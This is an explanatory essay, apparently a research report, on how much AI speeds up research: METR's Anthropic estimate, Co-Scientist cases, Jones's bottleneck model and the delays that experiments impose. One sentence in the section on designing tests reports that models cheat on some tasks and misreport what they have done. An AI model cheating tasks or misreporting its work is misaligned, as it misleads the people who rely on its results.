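METR thinks both happened. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, which implies that Anthropic would have sped up by roughly a fifth without it. The main estimate is uncertain, and according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its calculation from a combined benchmark score gives 1.9 for Anthropic but 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than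 its rivals' models.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

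DeepMind's index could have stayed steady even if AI was contributing, because new improvements may be getting harder to find. A laboratory might then need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace. DeepMind may also be at an earlier stage than Anthropic. In an interview published by The News International on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. That is hard to reconcile with the October report, unless the change came quickly or he was counting contributions that the index does not show.

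People outside the companies see less of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that released models alone could suggest one jump and otherwise steady progress. That interpretation is hard to defend when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Staff impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. Anthropic had said it took seriously an estimate that its Mythos model made its employees four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if this were true, the company would be just as happy if its technical staff had no AI but could each do four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely. METR had similar doubts about an Anthropic staff survey earlier in 2026, because of its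 small sample and the framing of its questions.

Companies can also understate how much AI speeds up their research. Anthropic wrote in an August document that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the document's private version.

### Hypotheses in the natural sciences

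Scientists in other fields now use AI for much of their reading. Google DeepMind reports that agents take minutes to search papers and databases that would take a person hours or days. The battery team began its search for additives this way. But a made-up claim on the tenth page of an AI's answer can ruin the whole answer, and it may take an expert to spot it.

Forming a hypothesis is harder to evaluate. The best-known case comes from Imperial College London, where José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of antibiotic-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. They found that some of the bacteria take tails from viruses and use them to get into other species. In 2024, before the team had published this, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. Two days later it returned five ranked explanations, and the first matched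 his team's. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

The case shows that an AI can propose, and rank first, an explanation that experts had reached after years of work. Penadés thinks that having it at the start would have saved his team years. But he already knew the answer when he described the question to the AI, so his description may have contained hints. The laboratory's result was unpublished, but earlier papers may have contained parts of it. Only the team's experiments could show that Co-Scientist's first explanation was better than its other four. The account also comes from Google, which makes Co-Scientist.

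A second case avoids the problem of a known answer. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, the scarring that leads to cirrhosis. He chose two candidates from his own reading and experience, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked scarring and promoted cell regeneration. The result is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. If exactly two of the five drugs worked and the lists had been drawn up at random, there would be a 30% chance that both were on Co-Scientist's list.

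Neither case shows how often Co-Scientist is wrong, since Google had good reason to report the successes. To find out, someone would have to record a long series of its suggestions in advance and test all of them, which is expensive because hypotheses are piling up faster than laboratories can test them.

### Designing tests, analysing results and writing up

AI can design a test and carry out the analysis when both take place on a computer. Chan and colleagues describe a system that generated machine learning research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading conference. Workshops usually accept more modest work than the conferences that host them. The Tokyo agent that grew thin films planned physical experiments, but only very simple ones.

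A biologist can now describe in plain language a program to clean and merge three datasets, and get a usable one from AI within minutes. Finding out why an analysis went wrong is harder for AI models. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some of the company's own research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Models also cheat on some tasks and misreport what they have done, so a person may need to check results that look finished.

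Much of the knowledge needed to design a good experiment isn't in any paper. Google DeepMind gives the example of knowing how to get a difficult cell line to grow. Scientists have begun to write this knowledge down in short text files that an agent reads before it starts work, but the files can only include what scientists can put into words.

AI can now write up research so easily that the hard part is reviewing it. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten major mathematical problems, which its model found using about $2,000 of computing. Mowshowitz reports that people then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, which also put the arguments into a form that a computer could check. Mathematicians posted 743 new combinatorics papers to the main preprint server in July 2026, up from 377 in January. Thang Luong, who led the work on Aletheia, warns of "proof indigestion", in which AI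 produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them.

### Research taste

Researchers call the ability to pick good questions and promising approaches "research taste". The most disputed question about AI's ability to do research is whether it has this taste.

According to Chan and colleagues, AI systems can in some situations predict better than human experts which research ideas will work and which next steps are worth taking. Mathematicians have also seen taste in OpenAI's proofs. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised one of his own favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that had almost nothing in common. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned.

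However, people had chosen those problems. In *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, Anderson (2026) half-jokingly describes the new way of doing mathematics as finding an open problem that a respected mathematician liked enough to write down, pasting it into a chatbot, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. That mathematician had already judged that an answer would be interesting and perhaps within reach. METR similarly points out that even when discoveries came from very simple prompts, an expert may have chosen the problem or checked the solution.

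Choosing good research questions is hard. Tao (2026), one of the world's leading mathematicians, argues that good open problems are becoming scarce because AI is using them up. Anyone can invent a new problem, such as finding some very distant digit of pi, but solving most invented problems would teach nobody anything. He compares this to a country being short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Alex Davies, who helps lead Google DeepMind's work on mathematics, can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide what to ask next.

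The two sides are partly talking about different abilities. One is predicting which of several ideas will raise a model's score. AI can practise this because an experiment soon shows whether the prediction was right, and it seems to be getting good at it. The other is choosing questions worth asking. It may take decades to learn whether a question was worth asking, because that depends on whether other people build on the answer. Nobody has a large collection of such outcomes to train a model on, and there is little evidence that AI can choose questions well in this sense. It may learn to do so indirectly, by imitating mathematicians' judgement as it already imitates their prose.

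Designers of these systems also have to trade caution against originality. Google DeepMind found that agents tuned for caution tend towards what is already known, while those tuned for originality make more mistakes. Human researchers face the same trade-off, but the many researchers in a field make different choices.

### Proofs and paid projects

The Remote Labor Index, introduced by Mazeika and colleagues in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for and that weren't chosen for their scientific interest. It measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at launch met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, and about 21% for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

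This is very fast progress, but the top-ranked model still fell short on nearly three in five projects, even though AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis by then. A computer can check a proof, which only requires that every step be correct. Only a person looking at the finished work can judge whether a client's project meets its many requirements, some of which the client never wrote down.

Failure also matters less in mathematics than in freelance work. In October, OpenAI's model made no reported progress on about 3,600 of the problems it was given, and this cost little more than the computing. A freelancer who delivered good work on only two projects in five would soon run out of clients. Until someone can check such work cheaply, a firm that uses AI for it has to pay a person to review every result. Much of the work around research, such as preparing a grant application or agreeing with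 a supplier on what a part must do, is more like the freelancer's work than the mathematician's.

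## How much faster does research go if only the thinking is automated?

Even if machines could think perfectly and for free, people would still have to mix chemicals, run tests and find money. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculates how much this remaining work would limit the speed of research. In the paper's main example, perfect machines doing only the tasks machines do today make research 2.25 times as fast. If they also do half of the tasks people do now, research becomes 9 times as fast, and if they do nine tenths, 225 times as fast. These figures depend heavily on one number that economists know only roughly.

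### Three quantities

Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, divides the research on any outcome into tasks. For a battery, the outcome Z might be the energy it stores per kilogram. The tasks have labels j running from 0 to 1, and r(j) is how much of task j gets done. The outcome then improves at the rate

Ż = ζ · Z^φ · [∫ r(j)^θ dj]^(1/θ)

The constant ζ sets the scale, and φ determines whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. The rest of the formula is a kind of average of all the tasks, and the bottleneck parameter θ (theta) determines which kind. With θ = 1 it is the ordinary average, so a laboratory could make up for bad experiments with good enough theory. With θ = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which stays much closer to the low values. In the 2026 talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones gave the example that the harmonic mean of one and infinity is two.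 As θ falls towards minus infinity, the average approaches the value of the weakest task.

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − θ). The model covers negative values of θ, for which the elasticity is below one. For example, θ = −1 gives an elasticity of 0.5.

Three quantities determine how much AI speeds up research:

- The automation share is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. Machines here include microscopes and centrifuges as well as AI.
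- The productivity of machines is how much of those tasks they get done, compared with people who cost the same.
- θ determines how much the slow tasks hold back the rest.

The laboratory has a fixed budget and divides it among the tasks so as to make the fastest progress. With θ = −1, the best plan is to spend on each task in proportion to the square root of its unit cost c(j), and progress per dollar is then proportional to

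1 / (∫ √c(j) dj)²

Each task's share of the integral equals its share of spending, so data on research spending are enough to calculate what happens when some tasks become free.

### Working the numbers

If machines account for one third of research spending and then become infinitely productive, a third of the integral disappears and progress speeds up by a factor of 1/(2/3)², or 2.25.

This factor is the product of two gains of 1.5 each. Spending the money that used to go to machines on people instead pays for 1.5 times as much of every human task. The unlimited supply of machine work also partly makes up for the scarcity of human work, which gives the other factor of 1.5. Most of the benefit comes early, since machines ten times as productive as today's already give a factor of 1.68, and machines a hundred times as productive give 2.04.

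Using today's machines for more tasks has a similar limit. If machines do half of all tasks for a third of the total spending, they must do each task at a quarter of what it would cost to have a human do it. Using them for every task at that cost would also speed up progress by a factor of 2.25.

Progress speeds up far more when machines become both better and more widely usable. If people keep a fraction ρ of their present tasks and machines do everything else perfectly, 2ρ/3 of the integral remains, and the speed-up is (2ρ/3)^−2. The second column of the table lists these speed-ups.

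| Share of people's tasks that machines take over | All machine work becomes free | Half of today's machine work stays as it is | All machine work becomes free, but the savings cannot speed up the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 | 1.5 |
| A quarter | 4 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Half | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Nine tenths | 225 | 18 | 15 |
| All | No limit | 36 | No limit |

Jones gives the results 2.25, 1.44, 4 and 225. The others follow from the same model.

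The paper defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold, because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of roughly 10 to 20. For a tenfold speed-up, 2ρ/3 has to fall to 1/√10, or about 0.32. People can then keep at most 47% of their present tasks, so machines have to take over at least 53%, however productive they are. If machines take over 60% of human tasks, they need to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines. If they take over 80%, they need to be about ten times as productive.

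The threshold also applies to the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has predicted. With θ = −1, if the geniuses could do less than half of what human researchers do, even millions of them could not make research ten times faster.

The second column is optimistic because better AI does not improve a particle accelerator or the building that houses it. If AI does only half of today's machine work and the other half stays as it is, perfect AI speeds up progress by 44% before it takes over any human tasks. A tenfold speed-up then requires machines to take over about 78% of human tasks, and even full automation speeds up progress at most 36-fold.

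### Amdahl's law

Jones compares the case of θ = −1 with Amdahl's law, a rule in computer science for how much faster a program runs when one part of it is sped up. If that part takes a third of the running time, making it instantaneous speeds up the program by a factor of only 1.5, because the other two thirds take as long as before. The program's overall speed is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of its parts, and the model combines tasks in the same way.

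The law gives 1.5 where Jones's model gives 2.25, because time saved in one part of a program does not make the other parts run faster, whereas a laboratory that saves money on analysis can hire more technicians. More money could have paid for the battery team to test more cells side by side, but it would not have shortened the 100 hours that each test run took. The more of the remaining work consists of waiting, the closer research comes to the last column of the table, where automating half of people's tasks triples the pace instead of multiplying it by nine.

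### How well does anyone know theta?

The estimate of θ comes from Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones's 2019 study of papers and patents in hundreds of fields. They measured each person's record of highly cited work, then looked at how well people did in teams. A team's success depended more on its weaker members than on its strongest, which makes θ low. It was negative in every field, with a median near −1.

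The study therefore measured how well a strong colleague makes up for a weak one, which Jones acknowledges is different from varying what machines can do. A team may do badly with a weak co-author because that person makes mistakes or slows everyone down, which reveals little about whether excellent analysis by a machine can make up for having few experiments. The paper suggests a more direct method, which is to vary how well each step of a research project goes and measure the effect on the result.

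Two further arguments support a low θ. The first is that research is sensitive to mistakes. AI benchmarks usually report the percentage of correct answers, which is an ordinary average, but a rocket with 98% of its parts working may still explode. If one failed task ruins the whole project, θ cannot be above zero, though it could still be either −0.2 or −1.

Enormous improvements in research tools have also not made research enormously faster. The matrix calculation behind one large statistical analysis would take Jones a lifetime by hand, and a computer finishes it in a minute. But economists' understanding of the economy has not advanced correspondingly faster. Telescopes and microscopes have improved human sight almost without limit, yet astronomers still puzzle over dark matter.

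This history fits a low θ, but it would also fit if the improved tasks were never a large part of research. According to the talk, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 in five decades. If calculation took 1% of research spending at the start and the elasticity of substitution is one (θ = 0), that improvement would make progress only about 50% faster. The historical record is therefore good evidence against easy substitution, but poor evidence for any particular negative value of θ.

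The speed-up depends heavily on the exact value of θ. With perfect machines and half of human tasks automated, progress is 4.3 times as fast if θ is −3, 9 times at −1 and 27 times at −0.5. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses a similar model for research on AI and considers elasticities of substitution from 0 to 0.83. If AI with unlimited computing power takes over 90% of tasks in research previously done entirely by people, output is multiplied by 10 at an elasticity of zero, by about 370 at the paper's central value of 0.61, and by more than 700,000 at 0.83. The central value comes from a model of AI and economic growth, and such models mostly rely on estimates of how well capital replaces labour in the whole economy. Neither this value nor the study of teams directly measures AI in research.

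### How much of research is thinking?

The assumption that machines take a third of research spending comes from official statistics, which put labour's share at about two thirds. *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), broadly confirm this. American companies paid for $681 billion of domestic research and development in 2023. Wages and benefits took 50% of it, company shares given to staff another 12%, and temporary workers 4%. These add up to 66%, excluding contract researchers employed by other firms.

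However, most of the remaining third is not spent on machines. Equipment that firms charged to the year's costs, together with depreciation on equipment, buildings and other research assets, came to about 5%. The rest included materials, rent, outside services and contract research, though some spending on machines, such as cloud computing, may appear under those headings. If the true share were 5%, perfecting every existing machine would make research only 11% faster. The mix also varies by industry. Gowder, writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, reports that manufacturers spend much more on materials and depreciation than other firms.

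The model also needs the fraction of people's tasks that consist of thinking, which we can roughly estimate from the same survey. Companies employed 2.1 million people in research and development in the United States, of whom 68% were researchers, 24% technicians and 9% support staff. If perfect AI took over all of the researchers' work and none of the others', progress would be about 21 times as fast, or 7 times if half of today's machine work stayed as it is. But many researchers also work with their hands, and some spend their time persuading managers and funders. If thinking is only half of a researcher's work, the two speedups fall to about 5 times and 3 times.

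This estimate does not appear in the survey or in Jones's work. It uses the number of people as a measure of the number of tasks, and it averages over very different fields. Software accounted for about 45% of the research and development that American companies paid for and did themselves, so research at a battery company involves more physical work than average.

Jones expects enormous speed-ups in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and modest ones in drug development and particle physics. The surge in proofs in 2026 fits the prediction for mathematics.

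### The list of tasks can change

The calculations assume that research consists of the same tasks before and after AI arrives, but a new tool often creates new work for people. In a published discussion of the paper, the economist Bronwyn Hall describes how computers transformed important tasks in particle physics while people's share of the important tasks stayed high. Automated thinking could also keep people's share high by producing more hypotheses to test and more results to check. The gain would then be smaller than the one in the table.

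A tool can also remove human work by turning a physical task into a cognitive one. Finding a protein's shape used to take long laboratory work, but Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predicts most shapes by calculation. Jones replies that the effect depends on how broadly one defines the outcome. AlphaFold greatly sped up shape prediction, but a shape is only one step towards a cancer drug, and later steps still need experiments on cells, animals and people. Jones said in the talk that "everything's the bottleneck until you get really good at it," and after that the other tasks become the bottleneck.

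### Can thought replace experiments?

Better thinking might also let researchers learn more from each experiment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on designing the most useful ones and analysing their results in detail. Nobody plans experiments that carefully today, because researchers' time costs too much.

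In Jones's model, better planning would make people more productive at the tasks they keep. If AI took over a quarter of human tasks and its planning made each hour of the remaining work ten times as productive, progress would be 40 times as fast instead of 4 times. But planning would have to improve all the remaining tasks by that much. Although it might help a chemist choose the right additive to test, it would not make a carmaker willing to pay for a factory.

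Research on AI itself offers some evidence on whether computing and researchers can replace each other, because its experiments run on computers whose cost economists can estimate. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If firms responded by using a lot more computing per employee, this would suggest that the two can replace each other.

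Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution at 2.58, which would mean that clever researchers can largely make up for a lack of computing. But researchers may learn little about a large model from experiments on a much smaller one. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for the growing size of experiments, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without more experiments.

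Both estimates use only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct data on how much computing went into research, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of the computing used for training. This assumption weakens the second estimate more, because it makes the number of large experiments a firm could run the same every year. If the first estimate were right, allowing for the size of the experiments should not have changed it. The results leave the question open for AI research, and they are an even weaker guide to chemistry, where a small computer model cannot substitute for a battery that has to last ten years.

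### Could theta rise?

Even if θ is −1 today, it could change over time. A laboratory that suddenly has unlimited analysis but no extra technicians can do little with it at first. Given a few years, it could design simpler experiments or choose problems that need less physical work. Economists often find that people replace one input with another more easily when they have time to reorganise.

Some models of AI and research assume a higher elasticity of substitution. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) multiplies four stages together: choosing questions, having ideas, designing experiments and testing. A weak stage still lowers the result, but doubling any stage doubles progress, however weak the others are. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) uses a version of Jones's formula with an elasticity of one. If machines take a third of spending,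 making them a thousand times as productive then speeds up progress tenfold, compared with a factor of 2.18 when θ = −1. Both papers chose their formulas for other purposes and do not show that research behaves this way.

Substitution could also become harder as AI improves. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the effect of better AI on AI research may weaken as human judgement, computing power for experiments or data runs short. An extra hour of planning might at first prevent a wasted experiment, but it might add almost nothing after a thousand hours.

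### A burst or lasting growth?

The multiples in the table show the speed of progress immediately after machines improve. Later progress depends on φ. If φ is below one, each percentage gain takes more research than the last, so a single jump in research effort raises the growth rate only temporarily. Jones cites evidence that φ is below one for both economic growth and computer chips.

The effect on productivity growth could fade quickly. In an example using figures from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, research effort grows by 4% a year and total factor productivity by 1.25%. If AI causes a one-time tenfold increase in research effort, without duplicated work, productivity growth jumps to 12.5%. It falls to about 3% after ten years and about 2% after twenty, then gradually returns to 1.25%. In the long run, productivity ends up about twice as high as it would have been without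 AI, equivalent to nearly 60 years of progress at the old pace.

A much smaller speed-up could achieve more if it lasted. Jones calculates that if growth were 2.6% a year instead of 1.8%, people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years as they are today. Growth would be 44% faster, the same speed-up as from perfect AI that takes over no human tasks. But the calculation assumes that growth stays higher for all 150 years, and by the paper's account of φ, a single improvement in AI would not be enough to sustain it. Slow progress in some industries could also hold back the whole economy.

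Research therefore keeps accelerating only if machines keep improving or keep taking over tasks. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would accelerate on its own if each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has raised productivity by 9% since coding agents arrived, and they see signs that this figure is rising.

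The human share of AI research may also be shrinking quickly. Tadepalli estimates this from the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In METR's tests, this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If work in AI research is split between long and short tasks as it is in METR's tests, each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work, and the human share falls by more than 90% a year.

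The estimate relies on tests because there is no public list of AI research tasks. Anthropic sorted its own model research into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one, but it published only the totals. A 50% success rate is also a low standard for research in which one mistake can spoil the result. Tadepalli replies that the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled just as fast at an 80% success rate. But METR's tests consist of software and research tasks done on a computer, so the trend doesn't show how soon machines will dry the powders, mix the electrolyte and seal the cells.

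## Why do experiments still take time?

Even if a machine could seal battery cells in a second, the battery team's voltage test would still take 100 hours. Experiments are slow mainly because natural processes take time, equipment and samples are scarce, noisy results need repeating, and researchers often don't know in advance what to measure.

### Four causes of delay

Many biology experiments have to wait for cells or animals to grow. The bacterium *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes under good conditions, while human cells divide about once a day. McCarty estimates in *Levers for Biological Progress* that copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells, a step in almost every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week. Malina estimates in *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* that one round of drug experiments in mice takes at least two to four weeks and costs at least about $1,000.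 Breeding mice with the right genes can take many months, and some diseases appear only when the animals are old.

Materials age slowly too. If a battery has to survive 1,000 charging cycles and each cycle takes four hours, the test lasts more than five months. Heating the cells speeds up ageing, but it may also cause failures that would never happen in normal use.

Equipment and samples are often scarce. According to McCarty, making the DNA for a single human protein costs several hundred dollars, and a machine for copying DNA costs between $1,500 and $50,000. The price of synthetic DNA fell from about $20 a letter in 2000 to about $0.10, but has not fallen since 2020. Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) says laboratories also typically need weeks or months to connect their instruments to each other, and offers a common standard meant to cut this to hours or minutes.

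Shortages can change the experiment itself. Robin, an AI system built by the nonprofit FutureHouse, identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness. It proposed tests on cells taken directly from retinas. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the laboratory used a standard cell line instead because it was quicker to get.

Money can remove some of these delays. Blekhman describes a San Francisco start-up, Capable, which announced that it could go from an AI's drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The company built its own mouse facility, got its procedures approved in advance and kept vets on standby. A large part of the usual delay must therefore be queueing and paperwork, though a 24-hour test still can't detect an effect that takes a month to appear.

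Noise makes experiments larger as well as longer. To show that a new osteoporosis drug prevents fractures, a company has to wait for enough patients to break bones, which happens rarely and partly by chance. Teslo reports in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that the final trials typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion.

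A simple calculation shows why the numbers are so high. Suppose that 3% of patients on the existing treatment break a bone during a three-year trial, and that a new drug lowers this to 2%. Each of the two groups then needs roughly n patients, where

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two fracture rates, and the factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The result is about 3,800 patients per group. If the drug halved the fracture rate, about 1,500 per group would be enough. A company can also shorten the trial by recruiting more people. Twice as many patients have twice as many fractures each month, so the trial could take about half as long if the drug works quickly and has no side effects that take years to appear.

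Not knowing what to measure can delay research as much as any of this. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, the head of FutureHouse, whose London laboratory spent six months finding out why a project was failing. A chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and interfering with an enzyme, which researchers wouldn't test for without a reason to suspect it. Malina explains that when a cell culture fails to grow, researchers may need several rounds of experiments, each taking days and ruling out one cause. The cause may be a badly prepared growth medium or vibrations from a building site next door. An AI could list more possible causes than a tired biologist, but a person or machine would still have to notice physical evidence such as an oily film in the dish.

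### Ten rounds of experiments

Suppose a chemist needs ten successive experiments to solve a problem. Each takes two weeks to plan and six weeks to run. AI could shorten the project by planning faster, by choosing experiments that reveal more, or both.

| What AI improves | Calculation | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 × (2 + 6) | 80 weeks |
| Thinking becomes instant | 10 × 6 | 60 weeks |
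| Better choices cut ten rounds to four | 4 × (2 + 6) | 32 weeks |
| Both | 4 × 6 | 24 weeks |

Thinking instantly would save the chemist only 20 weeks, while choosing better experiments would save 48, even if each choice still took two weeks. Intelligence therefore helps most by reducing the number of experiments needed. Blekhman calculates that if reading and forming hypotheses take 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. This is correct if the set of experiments is fixed, but better hypotheses would make some of those experiments unnecessary.

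Extra laboratories would not shorten the chain, because the chemist needs each result to plan the next experiment. A hundred copies of the first experiment would still take six weeks. She could run the follow-ups to every possible result at the same time, but with three possible results per experiment, ten rounds would take 29,524 experiments, and this would work only if none of them needed a material made in an earlier round. Extra laboratories would help much more with a list she can test in any order, such as 1,000 known additives.

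Even if the first experiment always gave the answer, the project would take six weeks, which is about 13 times as fast as before. Any further speedup would require a faster experiment.

It is unclear how well AI can choose experiments. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Automated evaluators, including leading AI models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A smaller model trained on the scientists' ratings did better and came close to the consistency of human peer reviewers. None of the AI models proposed, without being prompted, that an effect might not exist. People do this more readily, and doing so can save a laboratory from a long search for an effect that isn't there.

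However, the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, so an AI that disagrees with them is not necessarily wrong. The reader who described the change to Robin's experiment also suggests a better test: a laboratory could try a few ideas that the AI ranked low alongside those it ranked high, and see whether the high-ranked ideas succeed more often.

### Amodei's estimate for biology

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has made the best-known estimate of how much AI could speed up biology. Economists ask how much one more worker or machine would add to output, and Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposes asking the same about intelligence. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Likewise, the "marginal returns to intelligence" are low wherever something else is in short supply. He lists five things that could limit a very intelligent AI:

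- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, hardware and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that even enormous computing power predicts only slightly further ahead.
- **People.** Laws, habits and governments are slow to change, and an AI that respected them would have to wait.
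- **Physical laws.** For example, a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before it becomes unreliable.

Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for instance by using experiments on cells to learn what now requires live animals. He guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

Amodei bases the estimate on his view that about one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of all progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are tools, such as CRISPR gene editing. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that they depend on skill rather than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Since most such discoveries don't depend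 on one another, many teams could work on them at once. Amodei concludes that AI could make them at least ten times as often. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments would inevitably fail and have to be repeated, with a delay each time.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks. Biologists spent part of those 25 years on experiments to find out what the bacterial system does, and better thinking could not have saved all of that time. Missed opportunities are also easier to see in hindsight.

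But the rate of discovery could rise tenfold without every project running ten times as fast. If the chemist's project takes 24 weeks instead of 80, running three times as many such projects at once would produce ten times as many results. Together they would need four times as many experiments a year as today, even though each project needs fewer. Amodei's estimate therefore depends on a large expansion of laboratories as well as on intelligence.

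Some critics think Amodei underestimates the delays. In an interview, he guessed that better drugs would bring clinical trials down to a year. Teslo replies that a drug's chance of success is separate from the time needed to prove that it works. In osteoporosis, experiments on rats predict the effect in people so well that 84% of final-stage trials succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, because proving that they work costs so much. This is good evidence that better prediction alone does not produce many new drugs. The trial calculation partly supports Amodei, though, since testing a drug that halves fractures takes only 40% as many patients as testing one that cuts them by a third.

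Other critics think Amodei is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion of his essay, one commenter objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the smartest people for 5 to 10 years, without explaining why. Others doubt that anyone can be sure a bottleneck is unavoidable when AI could think about it more than humanity has thought about any subject. They also expect humanlike robots to speed up experiments at least tenfold. A reader's reply to Teslo at Asimov Press adds that we can learn little from today's slow trials about a world with a century of new science. The mathematician John von Neumann discovered no drugs, but he helped invent the digital computer, which has helped others discover many.

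Amodei expects AI to improve itself, but thinks the extra intelligence will matter less and less as other factors limit progress. The chemist's project shows why this could be true. A far more intelligent machine might need two rounds of experiments instead of four, but it would still need at least one. Robots that worked ten times as fast would handle samples more quickly, but the cells would still take as long to divide. The strongest part of the optimists' case is that AI might replace the six-week experiment with another kind that takes an hour. Von Neumann's computer did something similar for calculation, but nobody can say in advance how many experiments could be replaced this way.

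### What AlphaFold replaced

AlphaFold, the program that predicts protein shapes, is the best test of whether calculation can replace experiments. A protein is a long chain of smaller molecules, and its folded shape helps determine what it can stick to. In July 2021 Google DeepMind released predicted shapes for nearly every protein in the human body. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes a structural biologist who thought at the time that everything he had been working on was "just … done".

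AlphaFold was possible because biologists had spent decades building a large, clean collection of measured protein shapes, the output was clearly defined, and scientists already knew how to check it. AlphaFold gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so researchers know when they still need an experiment.

Most of the other slow steps in drug discovery remain. AlphaFold does not predict whether a living cell will make a protein, so biologists still have to order the DNA, insert it and wait. Malina says this takes weeks of tedious work. The DNA for a protein of 1,000 amino acids has 3,000 letters and costs about $300. Biologists also cannot tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it would stop a disease. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and a tumour can send signals that prepare distant organs for its cells before any have spread.

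According to Transformer, no drug labelled as discovered by AI had reached the market by August 2026. This is weak evidence against AlphaFold, since a drug begun in 2021 would usually still be in development. But it shows that AlphaFold's predicted protein shapes have so far removed little of the total time drug development takes.

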